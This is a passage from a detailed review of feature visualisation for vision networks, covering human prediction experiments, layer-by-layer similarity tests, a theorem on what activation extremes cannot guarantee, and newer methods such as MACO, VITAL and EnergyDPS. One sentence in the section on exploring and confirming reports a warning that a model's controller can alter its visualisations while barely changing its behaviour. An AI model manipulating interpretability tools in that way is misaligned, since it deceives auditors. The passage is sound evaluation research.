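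The advantage photographs had in the earlier test also disappeared, possibly because recognizing an object was no longer enough. The two photographs in that test usually showed different things, so a person who had noticed dogs in the reference images could look for the dog. In the new test, the two were copies of the same photograph, so both contained the dog, and the person had to know which part of it mattered.

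### Larger and newer networks

InceptionV1 dates from 2014, and researchers had tuned their synthesised images largely on it. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) therefore repeated the test, a choice between two photographs, on nine networks. The smallest was InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, and the largest had 89 million. Most had learned from about a million images, but two versions of CLIP had learned from 400 million. The study tested 84 units per network and collected answers from 30 people for each unit.

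With photographs as a guide, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, and no network was easier than InceptionV1. People did slightly worse on the newest designs, including the vision transformers. There had been some reason to hope that larger networks would be easier to understand, because a network with more units has less need for superposition, so each unit could respond to fewer things.

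Photographs were more helpful than synthesised images for all seven convolutional networks. The researchers adjusted the length of the search and the strength of the diversity term for each unit, so that settings chosen for InceptionV1 would not put the other networks at a disadvantage. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 gave much more helpful synthesised images than the ordinary version, but photographs that excited its units were still far better. The researchers did not test synthesised images of the two transformers because the available method for making them added large-scale noise, and they considered this little more than a random search.

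All of these scores come from photographs at the extremes of a unit's activation. Zimmermann and colleagues made the choice slightly harder for two networks. They took the strong photograph from the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top, and moved the weak one away from its extreme by a similar amount. Accuracy fell sharply when people had photographs as a guide, and almost to chance when they had synthesised images.

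This is stronger evidence against synthesised images than the gap between 82% and 92%. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit unusually strongly, so a picture that does not help people recognise it is a poor guide to how the unit ordinarily responds. The researchers considered whether units might respond to different things at different strengths, which would make the harder task unfair. They found that activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate group of very strong ones. But this does not rule out the possibility, since CLIP's East Africa unit responded to different things at medium strength than at its strongest.

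### Right answers by elimination

Several participants in Borowski and colleagues' experiments said they had relied on the images that activated a unit least. If one of the two photographs clearly resembled those images, the other had to be the answer. For example, if the weakly activating images all show corn and one photograph shows a cornfield, a participant can choose the other photograph without any idea of what the unit detects.

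Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this strategy helps. They kept the weakly activating photographs but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the ranking (number 25,000 of 50,000). The replacements carry almost no information about what activates the unit, so people who relied on them should have been right half the time. For ResNet-50, 62 people were right in 60.0% of 2,480 trials. For ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, 46 people were right in 53.6% of 1,840 trials.

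The 2023 experiment gave ResNet-50 the higher score of the two, but the order reversed when Colin and colleagues subtracted the new baselines. The last column of the table shows another possible correction, which divides the gain by the distance between the baseline and a perfect score.

| Network | Score in 2023 | Score with uninformative images | Gain | Gain as a share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
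| ResNet-50 | 83% | 60.0% | 23.0 points | 57.5% |
| ViT-B/32 | 80% | 53.6% | 26.4 points | 56.9% |

The two networks are nearly tied under the second correction, with ResNet-50 slightly ahead. ResNet-50 could gain at most 40 points over its baseline, and the transformer at most 46.4. The baselines are also uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of 58.1% to 62.0% for ResNet-50 and 51.3% to 55.9% for the transformer. The control experiment shows convincingly that raw scores for different networks are not comparable, but it does not establish which of these two is easier to understand.

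Elimination could also have exaggerated the advantage of photographs over synthesised images, since it is easier to match a photograph of corn to other photographs of corn than to a synthesised pattern. But in Borowski and colleagues' second experiment, photographs were still more helpful in trials without any weakly activating images. With one strongly activating image as the only reference, people were right 73% of the time if it was a photograph and about 65% if it was synthesised.

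### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two tasks that participants can't solve by elimination. In one, the participant clicks on the part of a new photograph where a feature seems to be active. In the other, the participant describes the feature in a short sentence and rates their confidence from 1 to 5. As hints, participants in both tasks see an image of the feature synthesised with a newer method called MACO, nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, and a heat map for each photograph showing where the feature is active.

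The researchers tested features from sparse autoencoders instead of single units. They compared six vision transformers. Two, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, had learned from labelled photographs. The other four were foundation models, which are trained on broad collections of data for use in many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 had learned from images without labels, and CLIP and SigLIP from images with text. All four were about the size of ViT-B. For each network, the researchers took 559 photographs and picked the three features that mattered most to each photograph's label. The analysis covers about 13,400 answers from 377 people who passed the quality checks.

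To score a click, the researchers compared it with a heat map of the new photograph. If *p* is the share of pixels with a lower value than the clicked pixel, and *m* is the share of pixels below the map's average value, the score is

0.5 · p / m, if p is less than m

0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

Suppose a feature is active only in a small area, so that 80% of the pixels are below average. A click on a pixel that is brighter than 95% of the others then scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.2, or 0.875.

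Colin and colleagues describe 0.5 as the chance level, but it is the score for clicking on a pixel of average value. Random clicks would score 0.75 − 0.5m on average, where m is the share of pixels below average. That is only 0.35 for this feature, but 0.5 for a feature spread out enough that half the pixels are below average. Features in the foundation models tended to be more spread out, so this effect would favour them and cannot explain why they did worse.

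People who don't understand a feature can also do better than random clicking by choosing the most prominent object. A similar rule was right 63% of the time in the test with covered squares. Giving people uninformative hints, as the researchers did for the older task, would show how much this strategy raises scores.

A version of CLIP measured how well people's descriptions fitted the most active parts of the nine photographs. A language program measured the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. The table gives the median scores, with click scores multiplied by 100.

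| Network | Click score | Fit of description | Agreement between people | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The fit scores look low because CLIP rarely gives an image and a text a high similarity. Descriptions paired with photographs of a different feature scored 0.19. When the researchers scored the descriptions with six other programs, ViT-B still scored higher than the four foundation models on all six.

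All four foundation models did worse than ViT-B on clicks, fit and agreement. The size of ViT-B's lead on clicks depends on the method used to make the heat maps. The same method produced the heat maps that people saw as hints and the ones used to score their clicks, so people may partly have learned what that method tends to mark. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against heat maps from another method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, but its lead over DINOv2 and SigLIP remained large.

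Across the six networks, better classification and segmentation went along with lower interpretability, with correlations from about −0.5 to −0.8. None of the correlations was statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that a network's performance is unrelated to its interpretability. Six networks are too few to support that conclusion, because even a fairly strong relationship could fail to reach significance in so small a sample.

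They also found that networks whose features were active in small areas had higher scores, with a correlation of 0.91 for clicks. That makes sense, since a small bright area gives people something definite to look at. The 2023 experiment found no similar pattern among individual units, although it used a different task and different measures of how concentrated the activity was. So small areas of activity may be only one of several things that distinguish the networks that were easier to predict.

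### Confidence and accuracy

People were most confident about their descriptions of DINOv2's features, yet DINOv2 had the lowest click score, the lowest agreement and the second-lowest fit. Average confidence varied only from 3.38 to 3.68 across the six networks, so DINOv2's top ranking is not very meaningful by itself. But people were almost equally confident about networks they understood to quite different degrees, which is more worrying. A researcher who judged these networks by how clear the pictures felt would have little reason to doubt DINOv2.

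The 2023 experiment gives a more direct comparison, because participants rated their confidence in each choice. Confident answers were more often right than hesitant ones for almost every network when participants had photographs as a guide, but for two networks at most when they had synthesised images. People therefore have little reason to trust their confidence about what a synthesised image shows.

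Even a correct description of a feature may not be enough to predict how active it will be. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues asked 16 people to name two sparse-autoencoder features and then predict how active each would be in different parts of new photographs. Most people correctly named the features as "branches" and "water", but their predictions were much less accurate. The average correlation between predicted and real activations was 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, where 1 would be perfect. A language model given only written captions of the parts scored 0.66 and 0.88.

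Two features are far too few for a general conclusion, but it makes sense that people could name a feature without being able to predict its responses. Knowing that a feature responds to "water" is not enough to predict whether it will respond more to waves, reflections or a wet road. Colin and colleagues' description task has the same limitation, because it measures whether the words fit photographs people have just seen. The click task is a better test of prediction because it uses a new photograph.

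### Several hints at once

Participants in Colin and colleagues' experiment saw a synthesised image, photographs and heat maps together. Someone could have ignored the synthesised image, studied the heat maps and clicked in the right place. The high click score for ViT-B shows that the three hints together are useful, but it is not evidence that MACO's images are faithful or that they helped. Researchers would have to leave out one hint at a time to find out whether the images helped.

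In the closest existing comparison, the 2021 test with covered squares, a group that saw five photographs and four synthesised images did no better than people who saw only one kind. That experiment used an older method and a different network, so MACO's images might still add something.

People's answers also depend on how well they read a picture. They could be reduced to guessing by a faithful image if it shows an unfamiliar texture, or reach the right answer from a misleading image because its colours happen to match. The test that Geirhos and colleagues propose compares activations inside the network, so it does not rely on a human reader.

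## InceptionV1: are the pictures processed like photographs?

A photograph of an aeroplane might raise a network's aeroplane score by activating units for wings and sky, while an image synthesised for the same class might raise it through other units. Geirhos and colleagues tested whether this happens in InceptionV1 by comparing, layer by layer, the activations that the two kinds of image cause.

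### Measuring similarity in each layer

The researchers chose units in the last layer, where each unit gives the score for one class, because it is clear what such a unit should respond to. The aeroplane unit should respond to aeroplanes, whereas people can disagree about what a unit in a middle layer detects. They picked ten classes at random and synthesised ten images for each, using the method from *Feature Visualization*. They compared these with photographs of the same classes that the network had labelled correctly.

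To compare two images at one layer, they ranked the layer's activations from lowest to highest for each image and correlated the two sets of ranks. This rank correlation is 1 if the two orders are the same, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. It depends only on the order of the activations, so activations of 0, 2, 5 and 9 from one image and 1, 3, 4 and 50 from another have a correlation of 1. Ignoring the sizes keeps the comparison fair, because synthesised images often excite units far more strongly than photographs do.

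Even unrelated photographs have something in common, such as a blue sky, so the researchers put the correlations on a scale with two reference points:

score = (r_synthesised − r_different) / (r_same − r_different)

Here r_same is the average correlation between two photographs of the same class, r_different is the average between photographs of different classes, and r_synthesised is the average between a synthesised image and a photograph of its class. A score of 1 means an aeroplane photograph correlates as strongly with the synthesised aeroplane as with another aeroplane photograph. A score of 0 means it correlates no more strongly with the synthesised aeroplane than with a photograph of a cat. If r_synthesised were 0.12, r_different 0.10 and r_same 0.30, the score would be 0.1.

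InceptionV1 has 138 layers and sub-layers, and the largest of these produces 802,816 activations. Comparing all the photographs of different classes would have taken about 1,800 years, so the researchers used a sample.

The scores were close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network. In those layers, a synthesised image resembled photographs of its own class about as little as a photograph of something else did. The scores rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same pattern.

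Low scores in the earliest layers are not a serious problem, because those layers respond to edges and colours, and a useful picture could have unusual colours. The scale also exaggerates small differences wherever photographs of the same class are hardly more alike than photographs of different classes. If the gap between the two reference points is 0.02, a change of 0.01 in the correlation moves the score by 0.5. The researchers left out layers with a gap below 0.01. Low scores in the middle layers matter more, because units there are supposed to respond to parts of objects, and a picture of an aeroplane should have the same parts as photographs of aeroplanes.

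The rise in similarity near the end is less reassuring than it looks. The search changes the image until it gets a high class score, so it was likely to make the activations just before that score resemble those of high-scoring photographs. Similar activations in a late layer can also come from very different activations in earlier layers, as they do for metamers.

### Other reasons for a low score

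Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation "does not explain how neural networks process natural images". A reviewer suggested a simpler explanation, that the network might process any unfamiliar image differently. To test this, the researchers repeated the comparison with two other collections of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but standard networks are roughly 10–15% less accurate on it. NINCO contains only things outside ImageNet's classes. In both collections, activations were much more similar between two photographs of the same class than between a synthesised image and a photograph, except in the last few layers.

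Ordinary unfamiliarity therefore does not explain the low scores. But both collections consist of photographs, and a synthesised image differs from all of them in style. A line drawing of an aeroplane might also score low, although people can learn a lot about aeroplanes from one. Running the comparison on drawings would show how much of the difference comes from style.

The layout of the images may matter as well, because the comparison counts a channel's activation at each position separately. If a channel for wings responds in the middle of a photograph and in all four corners of a synthesised image, the ranks differ even though the same channel responded to both. ImageNet photographs often show one object near the centre, whereas synthesised images tend to repeat its parts across the whole frame. The grid of positions shrinks with depth and the last layers have no positions, so layout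 could account for part of the rise near the end. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing the images would help to settle this.

The conclusion is also broader than the experiment, which tested only one network, one way of synthesising images and last-layer units. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that results might differ for other networks. In InceptionV1, the pictures of the curve detectors agreed well with photographs and drawings, and people who had seen images synthesised for middle-layer units could predict the units' responses better than chance. The layer comparison is strong evidence against trusting pictures of whole classes, and a reason to run the same comparison on pictures of other units.

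### Two functions with the same extremes

Geirhos and colleagues then considered whether any improved version of activation maximisation could come with a guarantee. They treat a unit as a function *f* that turns an image *x* into an activation between 0 and 1. Suppose a researcher searches for the images that give the highest and lowest activations, and both searches succeed perfectly, so that the researcher knows the two images and their activations. The theorem concerns how well the researcher can then predict *f* for other images.

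In a simple case, images differ only in the fraction x that is grass, from 0 (none) to 1 (nothing but grass). One unit's activation is x and another's is x²⁰. Both activations have their lowest value, 0, at x = 0 and their highest value, 1, at x = 1, so the two units have identical pictures. For a photograph that is 80% grass, the first unit's activation is 0.8 and the second's is about 0.01.

The researchers set three levels of prediction. The hardest is to give the exact activation, the next is to get within a chosen error, and the easiest is to say whether the activation is nearer to the highest value or the lowest. Someone who knows only the extremes fails all three in this case, where one unit's activation is 0.8 and the other's is 0.01. The safest guess is 0.5, which can't be off by more than 0.5 for any function, but here it is off by 0.3 for the first unit and 0.49 for the second.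 Nor can they tell from the extremes that the first activation is nearer the highest value and the second nearer the lowest.

According to the theorem, no rule for making predictions from the extremes can guarantee anything better than this halfway guess. For any such rule and any function, there is another function with the same extremes for which

largest error ≥ (f_max − f_min) / 2

The proof uses two simple functions like these, where x is the fraction of the image that is grass. The first, max(0, 2x − 1), stays at 0 until half the image is grass and then climbs steadily to 1. A single ReLU unit can compute it. The second, 1 − max(0, 1 − 2x), climbs to 1 by the halfway point and stays there. At the halfway point, the first gives 0 and the second gives 1, so any single prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them.

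The researchers repeated the analysis with increasingly strong assumptions about the function. In the table, "No" means that the extremes do not guarantee a prediction of that grade.

| What the researcher knows about the function | Exact value | Within a chosen error | Nearer highest or lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a black box) | No | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No | No |
| It is a neural network trained to minimise its error | No | No | No |
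| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | No | No | Only if the limit is low |
| It is made of straight pieces, like a ReLU network | No | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls (monotonic) | No | No | No |
| It never curves downwards (convex) | No | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No | No |
| It is a straight line with one input | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

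The grass example covers two of these rows, because x and x²⁰ both always rise and never curve downwards. A limit on the slope helps only if it is tight. If the slope can't exceed 1, x is the only candidate, because the activation has to follow a straight line to get from 0 to 1, but a limit of 2 allows both functions from the proof.

The "No" for weighted sums is more surprising, since they are the simplest model of how a score depends on pixels. Take two units that each see two pixels, *a* and *b*, with values between 0 (black) and 1 (white):

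first unit: 0.9a − 0.1b + 0.1

second unit: 0.1a − 0.9b + 0.9

Both units reach their highest activation, 1, when *a* is white and *b* is black, and their lowest, 0, when the colours are reversed. When both pixels are white, the first unit gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1. The pictures show whether to make each pixel lighter or darker, but not how much each pixel matters.

For weighted sums, a penalty can restore the missing information, as Geirhos and colleagues point out. If the search subtracts the squared distance of each pixel from mid-grey, the best image for the first unit is (0.95, 0.45) and the best for the second is (0.55, 0.05). The pixel that matters more is now further from grey. Since most published pictures come from searches with a penalty, the "No" for weighted sums applies less directly to them. But a deep network is far from a weighted sum, and no comparable guarantee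 exists for it.

### Guarantees and trained networks

A guarantee has to hold for even the most awkward function possible, and trained networks may contain few awkward ones. For the row about trained networks, the proof constructs training data for which the awkward function is the best possible fit. This shows that some data would produce such a unit, but not that ImageNet does. The researchers reply that their counterexamples are simple enough for a network to learn easily. They leave open how often networks learn such functions, because answering that would require understanding much better which functions training produces.

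The argument also applies to real photographs, because knowing the ten that excite a unit most does not determine how it responds to the next one. Yet people guided by such photographs predicted units' responses well, at least when the test photographs were also extreme. The theorem therefore can't explain why synthesised images helped people less than photographs did.

Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction between their theorem and people's success. A way of reading pictures that works for one function must be wrong about another with the same extremes, and the person using it cannot know in advance which function they are looking at. But a researcher can learn a good deal by setting some photographs aside, predicting the unit's responses to them and then measuring those responses. Like most evidence about how a machine behaves, the results don't guarantee how the unit will respond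 to the next photograph.

Under the theory, units that behave more simply should be easier to interpret. The researchers tested this on 84 units of InceptionV1 for which they already had people's prediction scores. For each unit, they started the search from 20 photographs that strongly excited it and measured how much the gradient changed direction between steps. For a weighted sum, it would never change. Units whose gradient turned less at the start of the search were somewhat easier for people to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between turning and interpretability. A second measure, how far the whole search strayed from a straight line, was almost uncorrelated with people's scores (0.02). The researchers consider this evidence very preliminary.

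Supporters of the method had not promised a guarantee. Olah and his co-authors wrote in *Feature Visualization* that the method alone "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". They also warned that the search generally gives only one extreme example, whereas photographs can show what excites a unit to different degrees. But in the same article they called the search a powerful way to understand what a model "is really looking for". The theorem is a fair objection to applying that description to an unfamiliar unit without checking it.

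### Pictures that stay closer to photographs

The nearest thing to a replication of the layer comparison is *Feature Accentuation* (2024), which covers 50 classes of InceptionV1 and uses ordinary correlation instead of ranks. Conventional synthesised images again had little in common with photographs in most layers. The paper also introduces images that start from a photograph instead of noise. In slightly simplified form, the search maximises

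class score − λ · ‖activations of the new image − activations of the photograph‖

where the activations come from an early layer and λ sets how closely the image must follow the photograph. At moderate settings, the new images had at least as much in common with other photographs of their class as those photographs had with one another. Without the penalty, they drifted towards conventional synthesised images. With a very strong one, they did well in the early layers but worse in the late ones.

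Part of this success comes from how the images are made. They begin as photographs and can't move far from them, and an unaltered photograph would reach the photographs' own level by definition. The comparison left out each image's starting photograph, but the image still has a photograph's layout, which may be an advantage.

The paper warns that a realistic image is not necessarily a good explanation. In one example, the search pushed a photograph of an iguana towards "school bus". The result looked bus-like, although the original photograph had strongly lowered the network's score for that class. A reader could wrongly conclude that the network had detected bus-like features in the iguana, so the paper recommends adding a heat map to hide the parts that did not contribute. There is some evidence that the images are useful. People predicted a unit's response correctly 58.4% of the time with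 one as a guide, compared with 55.9% with a strongly activating photograph and 50.3% with no guide.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) makes a picture of a class by matching the activations of photographs rather than maximising activation. It records the activations that photographs of the class cause in a few layers, then adjusts an image until each channel has a similar spread of values. To compare the two sets of activations, it sorts both and penalises differences between values of the same rank. Suppose a channel for wings gives 0, 0, 1 and 5 at four positions in the photographs. An image covered in wings gives 5 everywhere and gets a large penalty, but an image with its wing in a different corner gives 5, 0, 0 and 1 and gets no penalty, because its sorted values are the same.

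Their results also count against the older method, from *Feature Visualization*. ResNet-50 gave only 21.3% of that method's images the intended label, compared with 99.9% of VITAL's. A search can raise one class's score and still leave another class's score higher. They also plotted activations from the second-to-last layer for five breeds of dog. The older method's images landed on a single point, away from all the photographs, while VITAL's landed in the middle of the right clusters. A third method's images also landed in the right clusters, but it was hard to recognise a dog in them, so resembling photographs in a late layer is not enough to make a picture readable.

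VITAL requires its images to resemble photographs inside the network, so the layer comparison would no longer be an independent check. Geirhos and colleagues describe another way a misleading picture could pass. If a unit responds only to grass, and the training photographs show cows on grass, a realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass even though the cow has nothing to do with the unit. Copying the activations of photographs could add irrelevant objects like the cow. For units inside the network, Görgün and colleagues try to prevent this by giving more weight to activations relevant to the unit.

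Researchers often test a heat map by altering parts of the photograph and measuring how the network's answer changes, but the network may process the altered photograph differently from the original. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) therefore compares each layer's activations before and after the change. Gradient-based methods generally led to larger differences than several other methods, though these measurements alone do not show why.

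### Exploring with pictures and confirming by other means

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthesised images to explore a network and form hypotheses, but not to confirm them. Crook had reached a similar view because researchers tune the method until its pictures make sense. Geirhos and colleagues also want anyone who proposes a new method to run the layer comparison, and anyone who uses synthesised images to also look at real photographs. They warn that someone who controls a model can change its visualisations while barely changing its behaviour, so outside auditors should not rely on the visualisations alone.

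In *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, images synthesised for the class "llama" contained diamond-shaped metal fences, which often appear in photographs of llamas and alpacas. It would be worth testing whether the network relies on fences by showing it photographs of fences without llamas, much as Neuhaus and colleagues did with bird feeders. Even an image that scored close to 0 in the middle layers could have suggested this test.

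Newer work still has to deal with the method's older problems. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) lists two of them, unnatural images and the biases that hand-designed constraints may add.

*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies the method to a model that predicts brain responses. For a brain area known to respond to faces, the image with the highest predicted activation was not clearly the most face-like, and the paper recommends choosing representative images by eye. Choosing by eye is reasonable when other experiments have established what the area does. If nobody knows what it does, Crook's objection would apply, and a researcher would have to measure how the area responds to photographs of faces and of other things.

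## DINOv3: many realistic pictures in place of one

Geirhos and colleagues tested pictures of InceptionV1's class scores. DINOv3, a family of vision networks that Meta released in 2025, has no class scores because it learned from images without labels. Anyone who wants to picture what it learned has to start from an inner layer.

The largest DINOv3 network is a vision transformer with 7 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as AlexNet. *UltraBench 2* (2026), a comparison of networks on ultrasound scans, reports that it was trained on 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts. During training, a "student" network learned to match the outputs of a "teacher" network, so nobody had to label the images. The researchers then trained smaller networks to imitate the largest one. Some of these are ConvNeXts, a recent type of convolutional network (*DINOv3*, 2025).

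In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (May 2026), Zhou, Luo and colleagues made pictures of features found by a variant of the sparse autoencoder, rather than of single units. They trained it on a middle layer until its features accounted for 85% of the variation in the layer's activity, so the pictures don't cover the remaining 15%. They call the network "DINOv3 ResNeXt Large", but DINOv3's convolutional networks are ConvNeXts, so it is probably the largest of those, with 198 million weights. If so, their results are only indirect evidence about DINOv3's transformers.

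The language model GPT-5.4 rated images synthesised for 100 randomly chosen features and 100 randomly chosen units, with four images for each. It scored how clearly each set of four showed a shared concept, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very clearly). Features averaged 2.90 and units 2.24. Although a clear concept is not necessarily the right one, the gap suggests that features are easier to picture.

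### MACO: fixing the balance of coarse and fine patterns

MACO, the method that produced the synthesised images in Colin and colleagues' experiment, still makes one picture at a time. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) applied the earlier method from *Feature Visualization* to a vision transformer. The images contained far more fine patterns than photographs, and adding more random shifts did not help.

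Any image is a sum of waves, from broad changes in brightness to fine stripes. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which fixes where its bright and dark bands fall. MACO sets every magnitude to its average across a collection of photographs and changes only the phases. The image is

x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ))

where *r* is the fixed list of magnitudes, φ is the list of phases that the search adjusts, and F⁻¹ adds up the waves. The software also crops the image at random and adds a little noise at each step.

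In the earlier row of four pixels, the stripe (1, 0, 1, 0) and its shifted copy (0, 1, 0, 1) have the same magnitudes and differ only in phase. A search like MACO could turn one into the other, but it could not turn either into plain white. Likewise, every MACO picture has the same balance of coarse and fine patterns, whether the unit responds most to clear sky or wire mesh. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that showing a false cue may require an image that departs from this balance. But average magnitudes contain no objects, so a dog in a MACO picture must come mainly from the network.

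Fel and colleagues synthesised 500 images of ImageNet classes from each of three networks and showed them to six other classifiers. For a ResNet, the other classifiers gave the intended label to 82–97% of MACO's images, compared with 20–64% of the older method's. For a vision transformer, they did so for 48–84% of MACO's images and 25–62% of the older method's.

They also measured the distance between the images and photographs of the same class in the network's intermediate layers, and MACO's images were closer. Geirhos and colleagues ask for a layer-by-layer comparison, but this measure gives only one number per network, so it cannot show where in the network the images resemble photographs. There is also no figure for real photographs to compare it with.

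In a test with 174 people, modelled on the earlier one with covered squares, MACO's images helped people predict the responses of last-layer units. The older method's images did not help significantly more than having no images. Nobody in the test saw photographs as a guide, so the test does not show whether MACO closes the gap that Borowski and colleagues found between generated images and photographs.

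### VITAL: copying the activations of photographs

VITAL constrains the activations instead of the waves, matching them to the activations from a set of reference photographs, usually 50. An independent layer-by-layer comparison would therefore have to use layers that the search had not matched. Görgün and colleagues did not make such a comparison.

They did show the images to CLIP, which had not been used to make them. For a ResNet-50, CLIP recognised the class in 66.6% of VITAL's images but only 12.9% of MACO's, compared with 69.1% of real photographs. For one vision transformer, it recognised the class slightly more often in VITAL's images than in photographs (68.2% against 64.8%).

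Another of their experiments shows how much the pictures depend on the references. They added photographs of other classes to the reference set and made new images from the same ResNet-50.

| Photographs of other classes added | ResNet-50 gives the intended label | CLIP gives the intended label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| 5 | 100.0% | 61.0% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 56.2% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 47.3% |

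ResNet-50's pictures became much harder for CLIP to recognise, even though the network had not changed. ResNet-50's own labels did not reflect this drop. A VITAL picture therefore depends partly on the network and partly on the photographs the researcher chose.

Görgün and colleagues also repeated the covered-squares test with 42 people, again without showing anyone photographs as a guide. For nine inner units, people were right 95.2% of the time with VITAL's images, 88.9% with MACO's and 87.3% with the older method's. In the 2021 experiment, people guided by the older method's images were right about 67% of the time, so the new questions were probably much easier.

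VITAL's images are not photorealistic, and Görgün and colleagues liken some to Manet's paintings. They suggest that diffusion models could make the images more realistic, but warn that these models may add details of their own.

### A set of images for each feature

Zhou and colleagues do use a diffusion model, and they also give up the idea that one image can represent a feature. They picture a feature with a set of images drawn from the distribution

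q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β · s(x))

Here *x* is an image, p(x) is its probability among natural images, and s(x) is the feature's activation on it. β, which is zero or more, sets how much the activation counts. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so dividing the right-hand side by its total over all images gives q(x), the probability of drawing that image for the set.

The formula is the solution to a precise problem. Among all distributions whose average activation reaches a chosen level, q is the one closest to natural images. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence,

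KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) · log(q(x) / p(x))

which is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as q favours images that are rare in nature.

Zhou and colleagues show a feature for which the choice of β matters. In images that excite it moderately, the main evidence is a green surface with lines, like a tennis court. Images that excite it strongly always contain a prominent tennis ball. To illustrate how β produces such a shift with made-up numbers, suppose that 90% of natural images are unrelated and have an activation of 0, 9% show courts and have an activation of 1, and 1% show balls and have an activation of 3.

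With β = 1, the three values of p(x)·exp(βs(x)) are 0.90, 0.09 × 2.72 = 0.245 and 0.01 × 20.1 = 0.201. They add up to 1.346, and dividing by this total gives 0.67, 0.18 and 0.15. The table repeats the calculation for other values of β. Its last row shows the result if a researcher instead keeps every photograph with an activation above 0.5.

| How the set is chosen | Unrelated | Courts | Balls | Average activation |
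|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 (natural images) | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.12 |
| β = 1 | 67% | 18% | 15% | 0.63 |
| β = 1.39 | 47% | 19% | 34% | 1.20 |
| β = 3 | 1% | 2% | 97% | 2.92 |
| Activation above 0.5 | 0% | 90% | 10% | 1.20 |

Nothing in the network determines the right value of β. At β = 3, a set of four images has an 88% chance of containing only balls, and a viewer would conclude that the feature detects balls. At β = 1, most of the images are unrelated to the feature. Courts make up at most about a fifth of the set at any value of β, so anyone who wants to see this weaker response has to compare sets at several values.

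### The biases in older methods

Activation maximisation corresponds to making β extremely large. As β grows, the set shrinks towards the single image with the highest activation, which may be nothing like a typical image that excites the feature. Adding a penalty R(x) changes which image the maximisation finds, because maximising s(x) − λR(x) is the same as maximising exp(−λR(x))·exp(s(x)). The factor exp(−λR(x)) takes the place of p(x), as a hand-designed guess about which images are natural.

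A search through photographs avoids unnatural images, but Zhou and colleagues object to its sharp cut-off. Photographs of a rare feature tend to cluster just above the cut-off, so a small change in it can replace many of them. In the example, raising the cut-off from 0.9 to 1.1 removes every court and leaves only balls, whereas a small change in β alters the set only slightly.

They also prove that, for the same average activation, their set is always at least as close to natural images as one chosen with a cut-off. In the table, the set at β = 1.39 and the set above 0.5 both average 1.20, but the first diverges from natural images by 1.02 and the second by 2.30. This may not help someone understand the feature. The first set is closer because nearly half of its images have nothing to do with the feature, while every image in the second set excites it.

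### Drawing the images with a diffusion model

Nobody can write down p(x) for real images, so Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model trained on ImageNet in its place. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and it generates a new one by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. Their sampler, EnergyDPS, adds a push towards the feature at every step:

1. Estimate the clean image from the current noisy one.
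2. Remove some of the noise, as the diffusion model normally would.
3. Measure the feature's activation on the estimated clean image, and compute how changing each pixel of the noisy image would affect it.
4. Move the image along this gradient, by an amount proportional to β.

Drawing exactly from q would require another correction at every noisy step, which generally can't be computed. EnergyDPS instead uses the gradient from the estimated clean image. The software also switches off the push whenever the activation exceeds a preset cap. The sets it produces therefore only approximate q, and they depend on the cap as well as β.

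A feature responds at 256 positions in the image, but its activation has to be a single number. Zhou and colleagues compute it as 0.3 times the highest response plus 0.7 times the average. A very strong response at one position can therefore score as high as a moderate response across the whole image.

### Results on DINOv3

In their main comparison, Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS against MACO and DiffExplainer, which adjusts the text prompt of a diffusion model. They tuned each method to reach about the same activation as the four ImageNet photographs that activated the feature most. QualiCLIP and NRQM measure image quality automatically. Four people and two language models, GPT-5.4 and a version of Gemini, rated sets of four images on the 1–4 scale. The table covers 100 random features, with the people's averages calculated from their individual scores.

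| Method | Activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM | People | GPT-5.4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.5 | 0.42 | 4.49 | 2.02 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.3 | 0.33 | 6.75 | 1.79 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.2 | 0.58 | 6.78 | 2.88 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

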